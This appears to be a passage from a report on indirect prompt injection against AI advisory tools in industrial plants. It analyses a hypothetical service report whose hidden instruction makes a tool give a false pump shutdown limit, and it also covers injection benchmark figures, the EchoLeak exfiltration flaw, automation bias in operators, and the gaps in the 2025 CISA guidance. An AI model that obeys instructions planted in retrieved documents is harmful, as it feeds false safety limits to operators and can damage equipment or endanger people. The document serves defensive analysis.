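For an advisory tool, as in the case of pump A, the relevant measure is the success rate of falsification, not the overall share of injections that the model resists. The tool's job is to report facts and base advice on them, so an attacker gains little by making it abandon that job. Exfiltration also matters less, at least on an isolated network, where stolen data would have no easy way out.

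### How far the Purdue results can be trusted

The documents were synthetic. Real service reports are longer and messier, which might make an injected sentence less effective or harder to notice, and the experiment does not show which. Every attacked prompt also contained the injection, whereas in a plant the tool's search would first have to retrieve the malicious passage. The 57.0% success rate therefore applies only once the injection is in the prompt, and the chance that a given malicious report changes an answer is lower.

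Searching for marker text is easy and consistent, but it is a crude way of measuring harm. A search would find the leaked reference number even though the same output warned the reader about the passage, which makes it much less dangerous than a clean-looking record with a false value. The method can also miss attacks, because an output that left out a true limit or softened a warning might contain no marker.

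The falsification results have a further problem. When the task is to copy figures from a document into a form, a model that copies a false figure has arguably done its job, and a careful clerk might have done the same. The design compares attacked documents with clean ones but includes no documents that simply contain a wrong number, with no attempt to steer the model, so it cannot show how much of the 97% is due to injection and how much to faithful copying. The operator sees a wrong limit on the screen either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for the choice of defence, because a filter that removes instructions will not remove wrong numbers.

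The paper gives no results for the 150 clean runs, which would have shown how often the models made mistakes without any attack. It lists Claude 4.6 Sonnet among the models tested, but its results refer to Claude Sonnet 5, a different model. It also reports 3,000 trials, but the stated design would produce 4,500. Six tasks, two routes, five aims, three wordings for each aim and five models make 900 combinations, each run five times.

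The reported percentages do fit a total of 3,000 trials. With 1,500 trials for each route, rates of 57.0% and 73.2% give 855 and 1,098 successes, or 1,953 in total, which is 65.1% of 3,000. Two wordings for each aim would produce that number of trials, but the researchers do not report dropping a wording or give grounds for doing so. If they kept the wordings that worked best, the success rates are too high. The code, which is in a GitHub repository according to the paper's appendix, should settle both questions.

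Most of the models were small or old by November 2026, so anyone choosing a model for a plant today needs newer figures. The same limitation applies to *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, an informal test from 2025 in which the blogger veganmosfet manipulated every model tried. The test also targeted an agent with write access to a simulated supervisory control (SCADA) application rather than an advisory tool.

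### What the newest models resist

Developers publish some of these figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

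According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic developed the 15-attempt benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

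Figures from different developers are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 3.77% in OpenAI's own test and 20.0% in Anthropic's card, where the attacker had 15 attempts. VentureBeat compared the main developers' safety documents as of mid-2026 and found that Anthropic had tested injection in four settings and OpenAI in one, while Google had published no injection benchmark.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has since brought together results for 78 models from many developers, though not every model has been run on every test. The company keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and collects attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two government institutes, describe a large competition of this kind, on indirect injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety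 Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the tracker's best and worst results, which appear below with those from Anthropic's card.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's card, quoted by Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Tracker, reported by iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Tracker, reported by iAfrica |
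| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic's card, quoted by Schneier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic's card, quoted by Schneier |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic's card, quoted by Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's card, quoted by Schneier |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 64.7% | Tracker, reported by Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | 94.3% | Tracker, reported by iAfrica |

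Small differences between rows from different sources mean little. The tracker ranks the two Gemini models first, with Anthropic's close behind, but Opus 5's 2.0% in July was lower than either Gemini figure, so the two sets of tests were probably not identical. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by differences between the tests.

That gap is a problem for isolated plants that run open-weight models, because the newest ones are not necessarily safer in this respect than the small Qwen model in the Purdue experiment. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a company hosting such a model itself would want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in by default, but plant owners cannot assume this given these figures.

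The risk is also higher than the lowest rates suggest, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If 15 attempts were independent, a 0.2% chance on each would give the attacker about a 3% chance overall. The reported 2.0% is somewhat lower, perhaps because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. An attacker who hides instructions in a contractor's report template that reaches a hundred plants gets a hundred attempts from one document. A hostile passage in a plant's index can enter the prompt each time someone asks about the pump.

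Some testers also get worse results from the same models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. These tasks are closer to an advisory tool's work than controlling a browser. PromptArmor says its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider. It also says its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% success rate that Gray Swan recorded. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the problem, so its claims need independent confirmation, as do a developer's tests of its own product.

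The larger problem is that the benchmark behind Anthropic's figures tests agents at coding, tool use and screen control, so the figures don't measure how likely a model is to repeat a false bearing limit. In Anthropic's card, attackers beat Sonnet 5 within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time. If that was also the Claude model in the Purdue experiment, a single falsification in an industrial document succeeded against it 45% of the time. Different tasks and scoring may account for part of this gap. The rest would be what Choi and colleagues' results predict for a model that has become good at refusing commands but still has no way to check facts. Running the Purdue falsification trials on Opus 5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 would be cheap, and plant owners would learn more from them than from another browser benchmark.

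### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-known flaw of this kind in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which became public in 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. According to Towards AI, the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that contains a hidden instruction. When the user later asks Copilot a question, the search brings that email into the prompt. The model follows the instruction and puts internal data in a link to an outside image, which sends the data out of the company without the user clicking on anything.

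Cohesity, a data-security company, lists EchoLeak among the exploits confirmed in production systems in 2025. This means the attack worked on the real product, not necessarily that criminals used it against customers. It still shows that retrieval attacks can work outside the laboratory. The first half of the attack closely resembles the pump example. The second half differs because EchoLeak needs an outside connection to send out stolen data, while a false limit only has to be read by someone.

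A flaw in Google's Gemini is closer to what an advisory tool would face. Towards AI also reports that hidden text at the end of an email could make Gemini's summary include a fake security warning. The warning appeared in the assistant's own voice, and a person reading it might act on it. No data left the company, and the model took no action.

Hidden instructions can also be in a document without its author's knowledge. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes finding one in a published report on bank deposits by the firm RWA.io. The firm was as surprised as he was, and he suggests that a likely source is the marketing agencies that format such reports. The same could happen to an engineering contractor that sends its reports out for translation or layout.

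None of these incidents took place in OT. The intruder Dragos described at Monterrey's water utility used AI models as attack tools and did not inject text into any of the utility's own tools.

A successful falsification at a plant might never appear in a public record. EchoLeak sends data to an outside address, which security staff can look for. In the pump example, by contrast, investigators would find a seized bearing and an operator who ran the pump past its limit. They would have good reason to blame the operator unless someone thought to check what the advisory tool had displayed.

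## Whether operators notice false information

False advice about a pump does no damage until someone acts on it, so the operator is the last check against injected text. CISA and its partner agencies recommend human review, which is only as effective as operators are at noticing false advice. Operators know their plant and have instruments that an advisory tool cannot alter. But attackers have tried to deceive plant staff before, and in experiments people often follow a wrong recommendation even when they could see the evidence against it with a mouse click.

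### Attacks that changed the display

The best-documented attempt is Stuxnet, malware built to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed two separate attacks from its code.

The first attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, which puts stress on their rotors. It took over the controllers of the plant's protection system, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, and played the recording in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build. The recording went to the operators' screens and to any alarm software, so neither would have shown a problem. Separate pressure controllers should still have opened the exhaust valves. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware recalibrated these controllers to read any pressure as normal.

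The second attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. In one run it raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. In the next, about a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and then brought them back up to speed. The attack suspended the controller's normal program, so a display that took its values from the controller would have gone on showing the last speed before the attack. Contrary to many accounts, it did not replay recorded readings. Langner thinks staff should have noticed eventually just by listening, if someone in the hall took off their protective headset.

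Nobody outside Iran knows how well either attack worked. Langner points out that the number of infected controllers is unknown and that the centrifuge problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. Stuxnet therefore shows how an attacker can hide the true state of a plant from its operators, but not how the operators reacted. They may have been slow to suspect an attack because centrifuges at Natanz failed routinely. Even official press photographs show the monitoring screen with grey dots marking failed machines.

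*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and others, concerns more ordinary targets. It describes a group that reached internet-exposed controllers in US water, energy and local government organisations. The agencies published it in April and updated it in July. The April version reported that the attackers had extracted victims' project files, which contain a controller's program and settings, and had altered the data on operator displays.

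According to the July update, the attackers had also modified and deleted parts of the controllers' programs. These changes "disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic", so a system could become unsafe without warning to its operators. At one site, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

The FBI, CISA, NSA and others document operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases. They mention no injuries or damaged equipment, and they do not describe what the altered displays showed, how long the false data stayed up, or whether an operator acted on it. Their advisory is good evidence that attackers falsify displays at ordinary utilities, but it gives almost no information on whether operators notice.

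Both campaigns required access to the controllers, while the attack through the contractor's service report in the pump example does not. However, the operator of pump A has a correct temperature reading and a real alarm, unlike the staff at Natanz, and makes a mistake only by trusting the tool's answer more than the alarm.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The idea comes from research on aviation and process control in the 1990s. It covers errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the operator of pump A does, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. CAISO's engineers would make an error of omission if an injected note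 stopped their tool from flagging a faulty outage card and they did not catch the fault themselves.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied both errors in a task that resembles control-room work. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the instructions. The students had to keep oxygen, pressure and other values in range in a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and also had two small side tasks. When something failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds.

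The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults. The main session had 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled 11 correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| Error | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
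| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Seeing the aid miss a fault made the students watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. Those who had only heard a warning watched just as closely once they had experienced one miss themselves. But neither group became more sceptical of the aid's diagnoses, presumably because all of these had been correct until the last one. The students treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions and lost trust only in the alarm.

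Most of the students who followed the false diagnosis had skipped at least one of the readings needed to test it. On the first nine faults, while the aid was still always right, they checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error. However, about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

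*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three ways of making this mistake. Some people do not collect the contrary evidence, some see it and decide to trust the aid anyway, and some look at it without taking in what it means. More data would do little for the last two groups, because they already have the contrary evidence.

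The 74% is a poor basis for predicting how power station operators would behave. Manzey and colleagues report that in a similar experiment only 21% of participants followed the false advice. Both samples were small, and each participant received only one false diagnosis, so chance could account for part of the difference. The students had only a few hours of practice and faced no real consequences if the simulated spacecraft ran out of oxygen.

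The evidence is mixed on whether owners can avoid the problem by having the tool give only information and leave the recommendation to the operator. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out after confirmation, and found a similar degree of automation bias with all three. But they also cite an experiment on aircraft icing in which wrong information from an aid did more harm when the aid added a recommendation. The pilots followed the recommendation even though the movement of the aircraft contradicted it. In the pump example, the false limit would be persuasive even without a recommendation, because an operator who believes the limit is 110 °C can work out what to do.

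### Whether professionals do better

Trained staff doing familiar tasks probably do better than students in a simulation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all had experts do tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine relied on online workers who were paid by the task and knew little about the questions they were judging, such as whether a convicted person would reoffend, so they had little reason to check.

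Some occupational groups may also be more careful than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something themselves, then could change their answer after a decision aid advised them. US military cadets at West Point were less likely than members of the public to switch to a wrong recommendation.

However, a study of radiologists, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that wrong suggestions had a large effect on experts doing their own job. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

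A bearing limit is easier to check than a mammogram because the operator can look it up, whereas the radiologist has to weigh one judgement against another. This helps only if the operator does look it up. The International AI Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Having to open a manual three menus away during a night shift may therefore be enough to stop some operators from checking.

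The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not fix it. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made automation bias errors more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on diagnosing tissue samples, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. An owner should therefore not assume that operators will catch false advice on a quiet shift.

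Fewer studies have tested language-model aids, and most of those are medical. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a leading language model showed significant automation bias when its advice was wrong. No published experiment seems to have given control-room operators wrong advice from a language model, let alone advice shaped by an attacker.

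The largest unknown is the effect of fluent prose. The aid in the Berlin experiment gave a diagnosis and a list of steps, while a language model can add reasons, arithmetic and a link to a source. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. An explanation could also help the operator catch an error. If the tool states that the pump's limit is 110 °C, an operator who remembers 95 °C will notice the discrepancy, but an answer that says only that the pump can keep running gives the operator nothing to check.

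These experiments may understate the danger because their aids made mistakes fairly often, and people become less watchful as a system proves more reliable. The tool in the pump example may have answered hundreds of questions correctly between March and July. Those correct answers would make operators more likely to trust the one wrong answer that an attacker needs at the right moment.

### What reduces the error

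Warnings alone appear to offer little protection against false information. The researchers had told the students who followed the false diagnosis that the aid could be wrong. A line under each answer reminding operators that AI makes mistakes would probably work no better.

Direct experience of failure works better, but operators need to experience the kind of failure they will later have to catch. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment whose results were the reverse of their own. Participants who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. A plant could run simulator drills in which the tool gives a false limit in one exercise and fails to report a developing fault in another, so that operators meet both kinds of error before a real attack. Nobody seems to have tested such drills against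 prompt injection, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the methods tried so far to get people to verify advice have had little success.

Such drills could also backfire if they stage too many errors. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than a run of correct answers, so operators might stop using the tool. That would be a loss, because people with an imperfect aid often do better overall than people with none. *Automation*, an early comparison, found that participants with an aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events on which the aid did not fail, compared with 83.68% for those without one. The prescribing experiment also found far fewer mistakes when the software correctly warned of them.

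A plant can also make checking easier. If the operator display showed the 95 °C limit from the manual beside the live bearing temperature, the operator could see the conflict with the tool's answer without searching for the limit. Software could make the same comparison automatically. A simpler measure is a rule that operators take shutdown limits only from the approved operating procedure, whatever the tool's answer. The rule is easy to write and spares operators from judging whether a plausible answer is true, though it will sometimes fail for the reasons these experiments suggest.

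### What a safety instrumented system catches

Some plants have a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the equipment, so it works whatever the operator believes. If pump A had such a system with a limit of 95 °C, the pump would have stopped at about 02:25, five minutes before the operator first asked the tool a question.

This is strong protection against the worst outcomes, but it is narrow. Engineers install these systems for particular hazards, mainly those that could kill people, cause a major release or destroy expensive equipment. Many bearings, filters and valves have no such system. The system also acts only when the value reaches its limit, so it would not stop bad advice from wearing out a machine early or wasting fuel.

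A safety system would not prevent an unnecessary shutdown either, because it is designed to treat a stopped pump as the safe state. Suppose the injected sentence gave a limit of 65 °C, below the bearing's normal temperature. An operator who believed it would stop a healthy pump, and because pump B is in pieces, the station would lose output. An attacker who wants to disrupt the electricity supply rather than break machinery might prefer this version. Experienced operators would probably reject the false limit, since they see the bearing at 70 °C on every shift.

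People can also weaken the safety system themselves. Maintenance staff sometimes switch off one of its functions for a test or repair, and a tool could wrongly report that engineering had approved this. The system's limits also come from documents. If an engineer used the tool to look up the bearing limit while setting up a new shutdown function, the safety system could end up enforcing the false 110 °C limit.

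An intruder with access to the controllers may attack the protection directly. Stuxnet's pressure attack did so, and the victims in the 2026 advisory lost shutdown logic, although the agencies do not say whether any of them had a separate safety system. An intruder cannot do this through a read-only advisory tool. A combined attack, of which there is no recorded case, would be more serious. The intruder would disable an alarm, and an injected sentence would give the operator an innocent explanation for its silence.

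### Which reading would expose the false advice

The 96 °C reading in the tool's 02:30 answer is correct, and a second thermometer would confirm it. The limit in the answer is false, but no instrument measures it, so the operator can find the error only by checking a document or remembering the correct value.

The ten-minute temperature checks that the tool recommended would make it seem more reliable. The display would show 98 °C at 02:40 and 100 °C at 02:50, as the tool predicted, so a careful operator who made the checks would keep seeing correct predictions while the bearing got closer to failure.

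The link to the service report might help an operator notice the false information, or it might make that information more convincing. An operator who read the instruction to AI systems on the last page would know that something was badly wrong. But if the contractor had instead written a plain correction to the limit, the report would seem to confirm the answer, and if the contractor had hidden the text, the operator would see nothing odd.

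Vibration is the most useful independent reading, if the pump has a sensor for it. A bearing that is breaking up usually vibrates more, and a sharp rise would be a reason to stop the pump whatever the temperature limit is. But vibration may still be normal at 96 °C, and the operator could take this as further evidence that the tool is right. The alarm at 90 °C is also a clue, because the tool's shutdown limit is 20 degrees above it and the manual's is only five degrees above. An operator has to know the usual gap to notice this.

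Other false claims about the same pump would need different evidence. The claims below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| False claim in the tool's answer | What would expose it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown limit is 110 °C | The manual, the operating procedure or the operator's memory | A second thermometer |
| The sensor has read ten degrees too high since the overhaul | A second sensor or a handheld thermometer | The manual, because the claim does not dispute the limit |
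| The last shift was uneventful, although the bearing rose from 70 °C to 85 °C | The historian's temperature curve | The alarm, which is silent below 90 °C |
| The contractor fitted a new bearing, so the next inspection can wait two years | The parts invoice or an inspection of the bearing | Temperature and vibration, until the wear is advanced |

The new-bearing claim is the hardest to catch from the control room. All the readings are normal on the day of the advice, so no alarm sounds, and they may stay normal for a year or more. Postponing an inspection is also an ordinary decision that saves money. A maintenance planner, not an operator, would probably make that decision, and even with plenty of time would have no reason to ask for the bearing's invoice.

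## The 2025 government guidance on AI in operational technology

A plant owner looking for official advice on AI tools would probably start with the guidance that CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. It explicitly covers language models and agents, and cyber security agencies from seven countries back it. Most of the advice would make a plant safer, but very little of it would have helped the operator of pump A.

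### Four principles and no obligations

The guidance sets out four principles for owners. The first is to learn what risks AI brings and train staff to work with it. The second is to decide whether a task needs AI, and to look at the data, suppliers and existing equipment involved. The third covers governance, testing and regulation. The fourth covers oversight and failsafes, so that the plant stays safe when the AI fails.

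The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law. It will probably have most of its effect through purchasing, because CISA and its partners encourage owners to put demands into their contracts with suppliers. An owner can ask where the supplier hosts the model, whether the tool works without an internet connection, and how to switch off its AI features. The agencies also want suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. A contract clause requiring this could help against injection, because a supplier that found its tool repeating false limits from service reports would have to tell every customer whose contract included the clause.

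It is unclear how much of the advice applies to language models, because the agencies place them mainly at Purdue levels 4 and 5. The fourth principle is largely about "AI-enabled OT systems", which the agencies define as OT systems or networks with at least one AI component. A tool on the business network that reads exported data may fall outside that definition, even if operators rely on its answers every night. The agencies probably did not intend this, because their example of good monitoring is a maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. But an owner who followed the definition closely could leave the pump tool out of the inventory and never log its answers.

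### Where prompt injection appears

The guidance mentions prompt injection once, in a table of ten risks. The table's first row, on cybersecurity, gives it as an example of a risk specific to AI. The guidance does not define the term, distinguish direct from indirect injection, or describe how hostile text might reach a plant's tools. For mitigations, the row refers readers to sections 1.2, 2.4 and 3.3.

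Section 1.2, on secure development, advises owners to check that security was part of the AI system's design, procurement, deployment and maintenance, and to agree with suppliers who is responsible for what. This is good advice for any software, but a tool built this way would still read the contractor's March report, because it is meant to read such reports.

In section 2.4, on fitting AI into an existing plant, CISA and its partners recommend encryption, access controls, intrusion detection and security clauses in cloud contracts. They also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. In section 3.3, they advise owners to test AI first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then put it into production. These tests would show whether a tool is too slow or disrupts other equipment, but the section does not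 mention hostile input.

A reader who follows all three references therefore finds no measure specific to injection. The cybersecurity row also omits section 4.1, which contains the advice on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would).

The gap may exist partly because the agencies' section on data security treats data mostly as training material that someone might poison, or as confidential information that might leak. The March report fits neither description, because the model reads it only when answering a question and it contains nothing secret.

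The guidance's worked example has the same gap. In it, a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, partly from maintenance records. The company requires that this data be protected in transit and in storage, and that any access or changes be logged. A contractor's report containing a hostile sentence could satisfy both requirements. The only risk named in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A false record, such as the claim that pump A had a new bearing, could just as easily make them replace it too late.

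### The nearest measures

Several of the guidance's general measures would help somewhat against injection. For example, CISA and its partners tell owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps. If the log contains the whole prompt, an investigator can find the sentence from the March report and rule out hallucination. The investigator can also search for other answers that drew on the same report, perhaps before anyone acts on them. But the agencies do not say that "inputs" includes retrieved passages. If owners log only the operator's question and the tool's answer, the investigator would see a reasonable question and a wrong answer, but not the retrieved text.

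Section 3.2 recommends inspecting prompts and outputs as part of data loss prevention, which uses software to detect confidential information leaving a company. This could catch exfiltration, one of the aims in the Purdue experiment, but not the answer about pump A, which contains no secrets. An owner could have the same software look for instructions in retrieved documents, but it would still miss a false value with no instruction attached.

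The agencies' example of anomaly detection is a statistical check for outliers in predicted equipment downtime. This check suits a model that produces the same kind of number every day. Outliers are much harder to define among written answers to varied questions, and a temperature limit of 110 °C would not stand out because it is not unusual for a bearing.

Red teaming is the most promising of these measures. A tester could put a false limit into a copy of a service report, ask the tool about the pump, and see which figure it gives. The agencies recommend regular red teaming but do not describe a test like this. A tester with a network security background might examine the tool's server and overlook the document archive. Owners who follow the agencies' advice to consult ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, are more likely to think of the archive, because ATLAS has an entry for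 prompt injection.

CISA and its partners suggest that people review an advisory tool's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. This would work well for a proposal to postpone an inspection, because a reviewer has time to ask for the parts invoice, but not for a bearing at 96 °C at 02:30, when the operator is the only reviewer. The experiments in the previous section suggest that people often miss a believable error. The agencies recognise the danger of relying too much on AI, and their remedy includes training staff to check its output against other sensors and their own senses. In the pump example, this would only confirm the temperature, which was correct.

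The guidance also recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the quality of the AI's output drops. An injected sentence about one bearing may leave every other answer as good as before, so the tool would probably never cross such a threshold. Fallback is more useful once someone suspects an attack, when staff can go back to the manuals for a while. The agencies also advise owners to include attacks on AI systems in their incident response plans. For a retrieval tool, the plan should specify who can remove a document from the index and how quickly.

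### Whether advice counts as a safety decision

The guidance's strongest statement is in the table's row on reliability, not the row on cybersecurity. CISA and its partners warn that AI can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

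Stopping pump A would count as a safety decision under the agencies' definitions. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, and the NIST definition they quote includes damage to equipment, so a seized bearing qualifies even if nobody gets hurt.

It is less clear that the tool made the decision. On a literal reading it did not, because it answered a question and the operator chose to keep the pump running. The agencies also say that language models can help infrastructure companies make better decisions, and that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They evidently did not mean to rule out all advice that might affect safety.

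However, the guidance's reasoning applies to advice at least as much as to automatic control. It warns that hallucination gives operators incorrect information for making decisions, and it lists unsafe operating conditions and damaged equipment among the possible consequences. This concern assumes that a person is relying on the AI's output, not that the AI is deciding alone. The argument is even stronger for injection, because a hallucinated limit might be too low or too high, while an attacker can choose whichever error does more harm.

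I think the statement makes most sense if the line depends on what the tool is asked to do as well as who operates the controls. A tool that finds the right page of the manual leaves the decision to the operator, while one that answers that the pump can run for another 70 minutes leaves the operator little to decide except whether to agree. An owner could draw this line by having the tool decline questions about shutdown limits and bypassed protection, or answer them only by displaying the approved procedure. Such restrictions are feasible, since GE Vernova's assistant already declines questions outside its eight operations. But the guidance does not define the line, and a supplier could argue that any tool complies as long as a person makes the final decision.

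### Standards written for office systems

CISA and its partners admit that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned to the deployment of AI systems into IT environments". They tell owners to work out how far these standards apply to OT, though a small water utility is unlikely to employ anyone who can. The guidance names three documents from the European standards body ETSI as a starting point (a later section covers the ETSI baseline).

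According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), IT staff divide their networks mainly to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, while OT staff do so mainly for availability and safety. IT can often tolerate some downtime, but an interruption in OT can have physical consequences. A standard for office assistants may cover how to protect the model and the company's files, but it is less likely to cover how to test whether an answer about a bearing is safe to act on, or what an operator should do about a running pump when the tool is suspect.

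### Data that only flows outward

The agencies' most concrete advice is about network design. They prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant network sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. When data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through an audited staging buffer, which holds data on its way out. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data through in only one direction.

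This strongly protects the controllers from an intruder who takes over the tool's server, because the server has no route to them. It also stops a manipulated agent from changing a setpoint. If a diode had been the only link between the office and OT networks at Monterrey's water utility, the intruder there would have had no login to attack.

The attack in the pump example doesn't need a path back into the plant network. The temperature readings leave through the one-way link, the AI tool processes them with the service report at level 4, and its answer goes to a person who has access to the controls.

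| What moves | Where it goes | Effect of one-way transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A command from the AI tool to a controller | Into the plant network | Blocked |
| An intruder's connection from the tool's server | Into the plant network | Blocked |
| The contractor's service report | From email to the archive, both on the business network | None, because it never crosses the link |
| Hostile text in an alarm comment or log entry | Out of the plant network | None, because it travels with the readings |
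| The tool's answer | To the operator, who can act on it | None |

Owners could reduce the risk from alarm comments by limiting what leaves the plant network. CISA and its partners suggest moving out only the "required features or summaries". If the plant exports only numbers and fixed codes, any hostile text in a comment stays inside the network. The agencies recommend this to keep the networks separate, but it would also remove one route for injection. However, the tool would no longer see technicians' remarks, which may be the best clue to a fault. A summary written by another language model would not give the same protection. The staging buffer would be a natural place to check outgoing text, though the agencies do not say what the audit should look for.

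One-way transfer is also hard to reconcile with another of the agencies' recommendations, that dashboards tracking the AI's performance should ideally appear within existing operator displays. If the AI runs at level 4, its dashboard needs a route back to the displays at level 2, which a strict one-way link rules out. An owner has to open a controlled path inward or give operators a second screen. For an advisory tool, the second screen is probably better because it keeps the tool's output visibly separate from the plant's measurements.

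Outward transfer is largely irrelevant to an isolated plant like the two that use GE Vernova's assistant, because the risk comes from files that staff bring in. For removable media, CISA recommends checking cryptographic signatures before allowing access. Like a hash check, a signature check would not keep out the March report, but a valid signature would help investigators trace the hostile sentence to the contractor's firm.

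### What the 2026 guides add

In January 2026, eight of the nine agencies, all except the NSA, issued NCSC-UK's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. It sets out eight principles for how owners design and manage connections to OT, which NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) describes as goals, not minimum requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* reports that the agencies list real-time analytics, remote monitoring and predictive maintenance among the benefits of connecting these systems. AI tools often do such work, so owners who install them will need secure connections. But a misleading service report can still arrive over a secure connection.

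CISA's zero-trust guide followed in April, written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. A zero-trust network does not automatically trust users or devices based on their location, and it keeps checking identity, context and risk. The guide does not mention AI. Its checks apply to people, devices and connections, which were all legitimate in the pump example. The contractor was genuine, the planner had permission to file the report, and the operator was entitled to ask the question. Owners could extend the same idea to documents, so that a passage would not gain authority just by being in the plant's archive, but the guide does not propose this.

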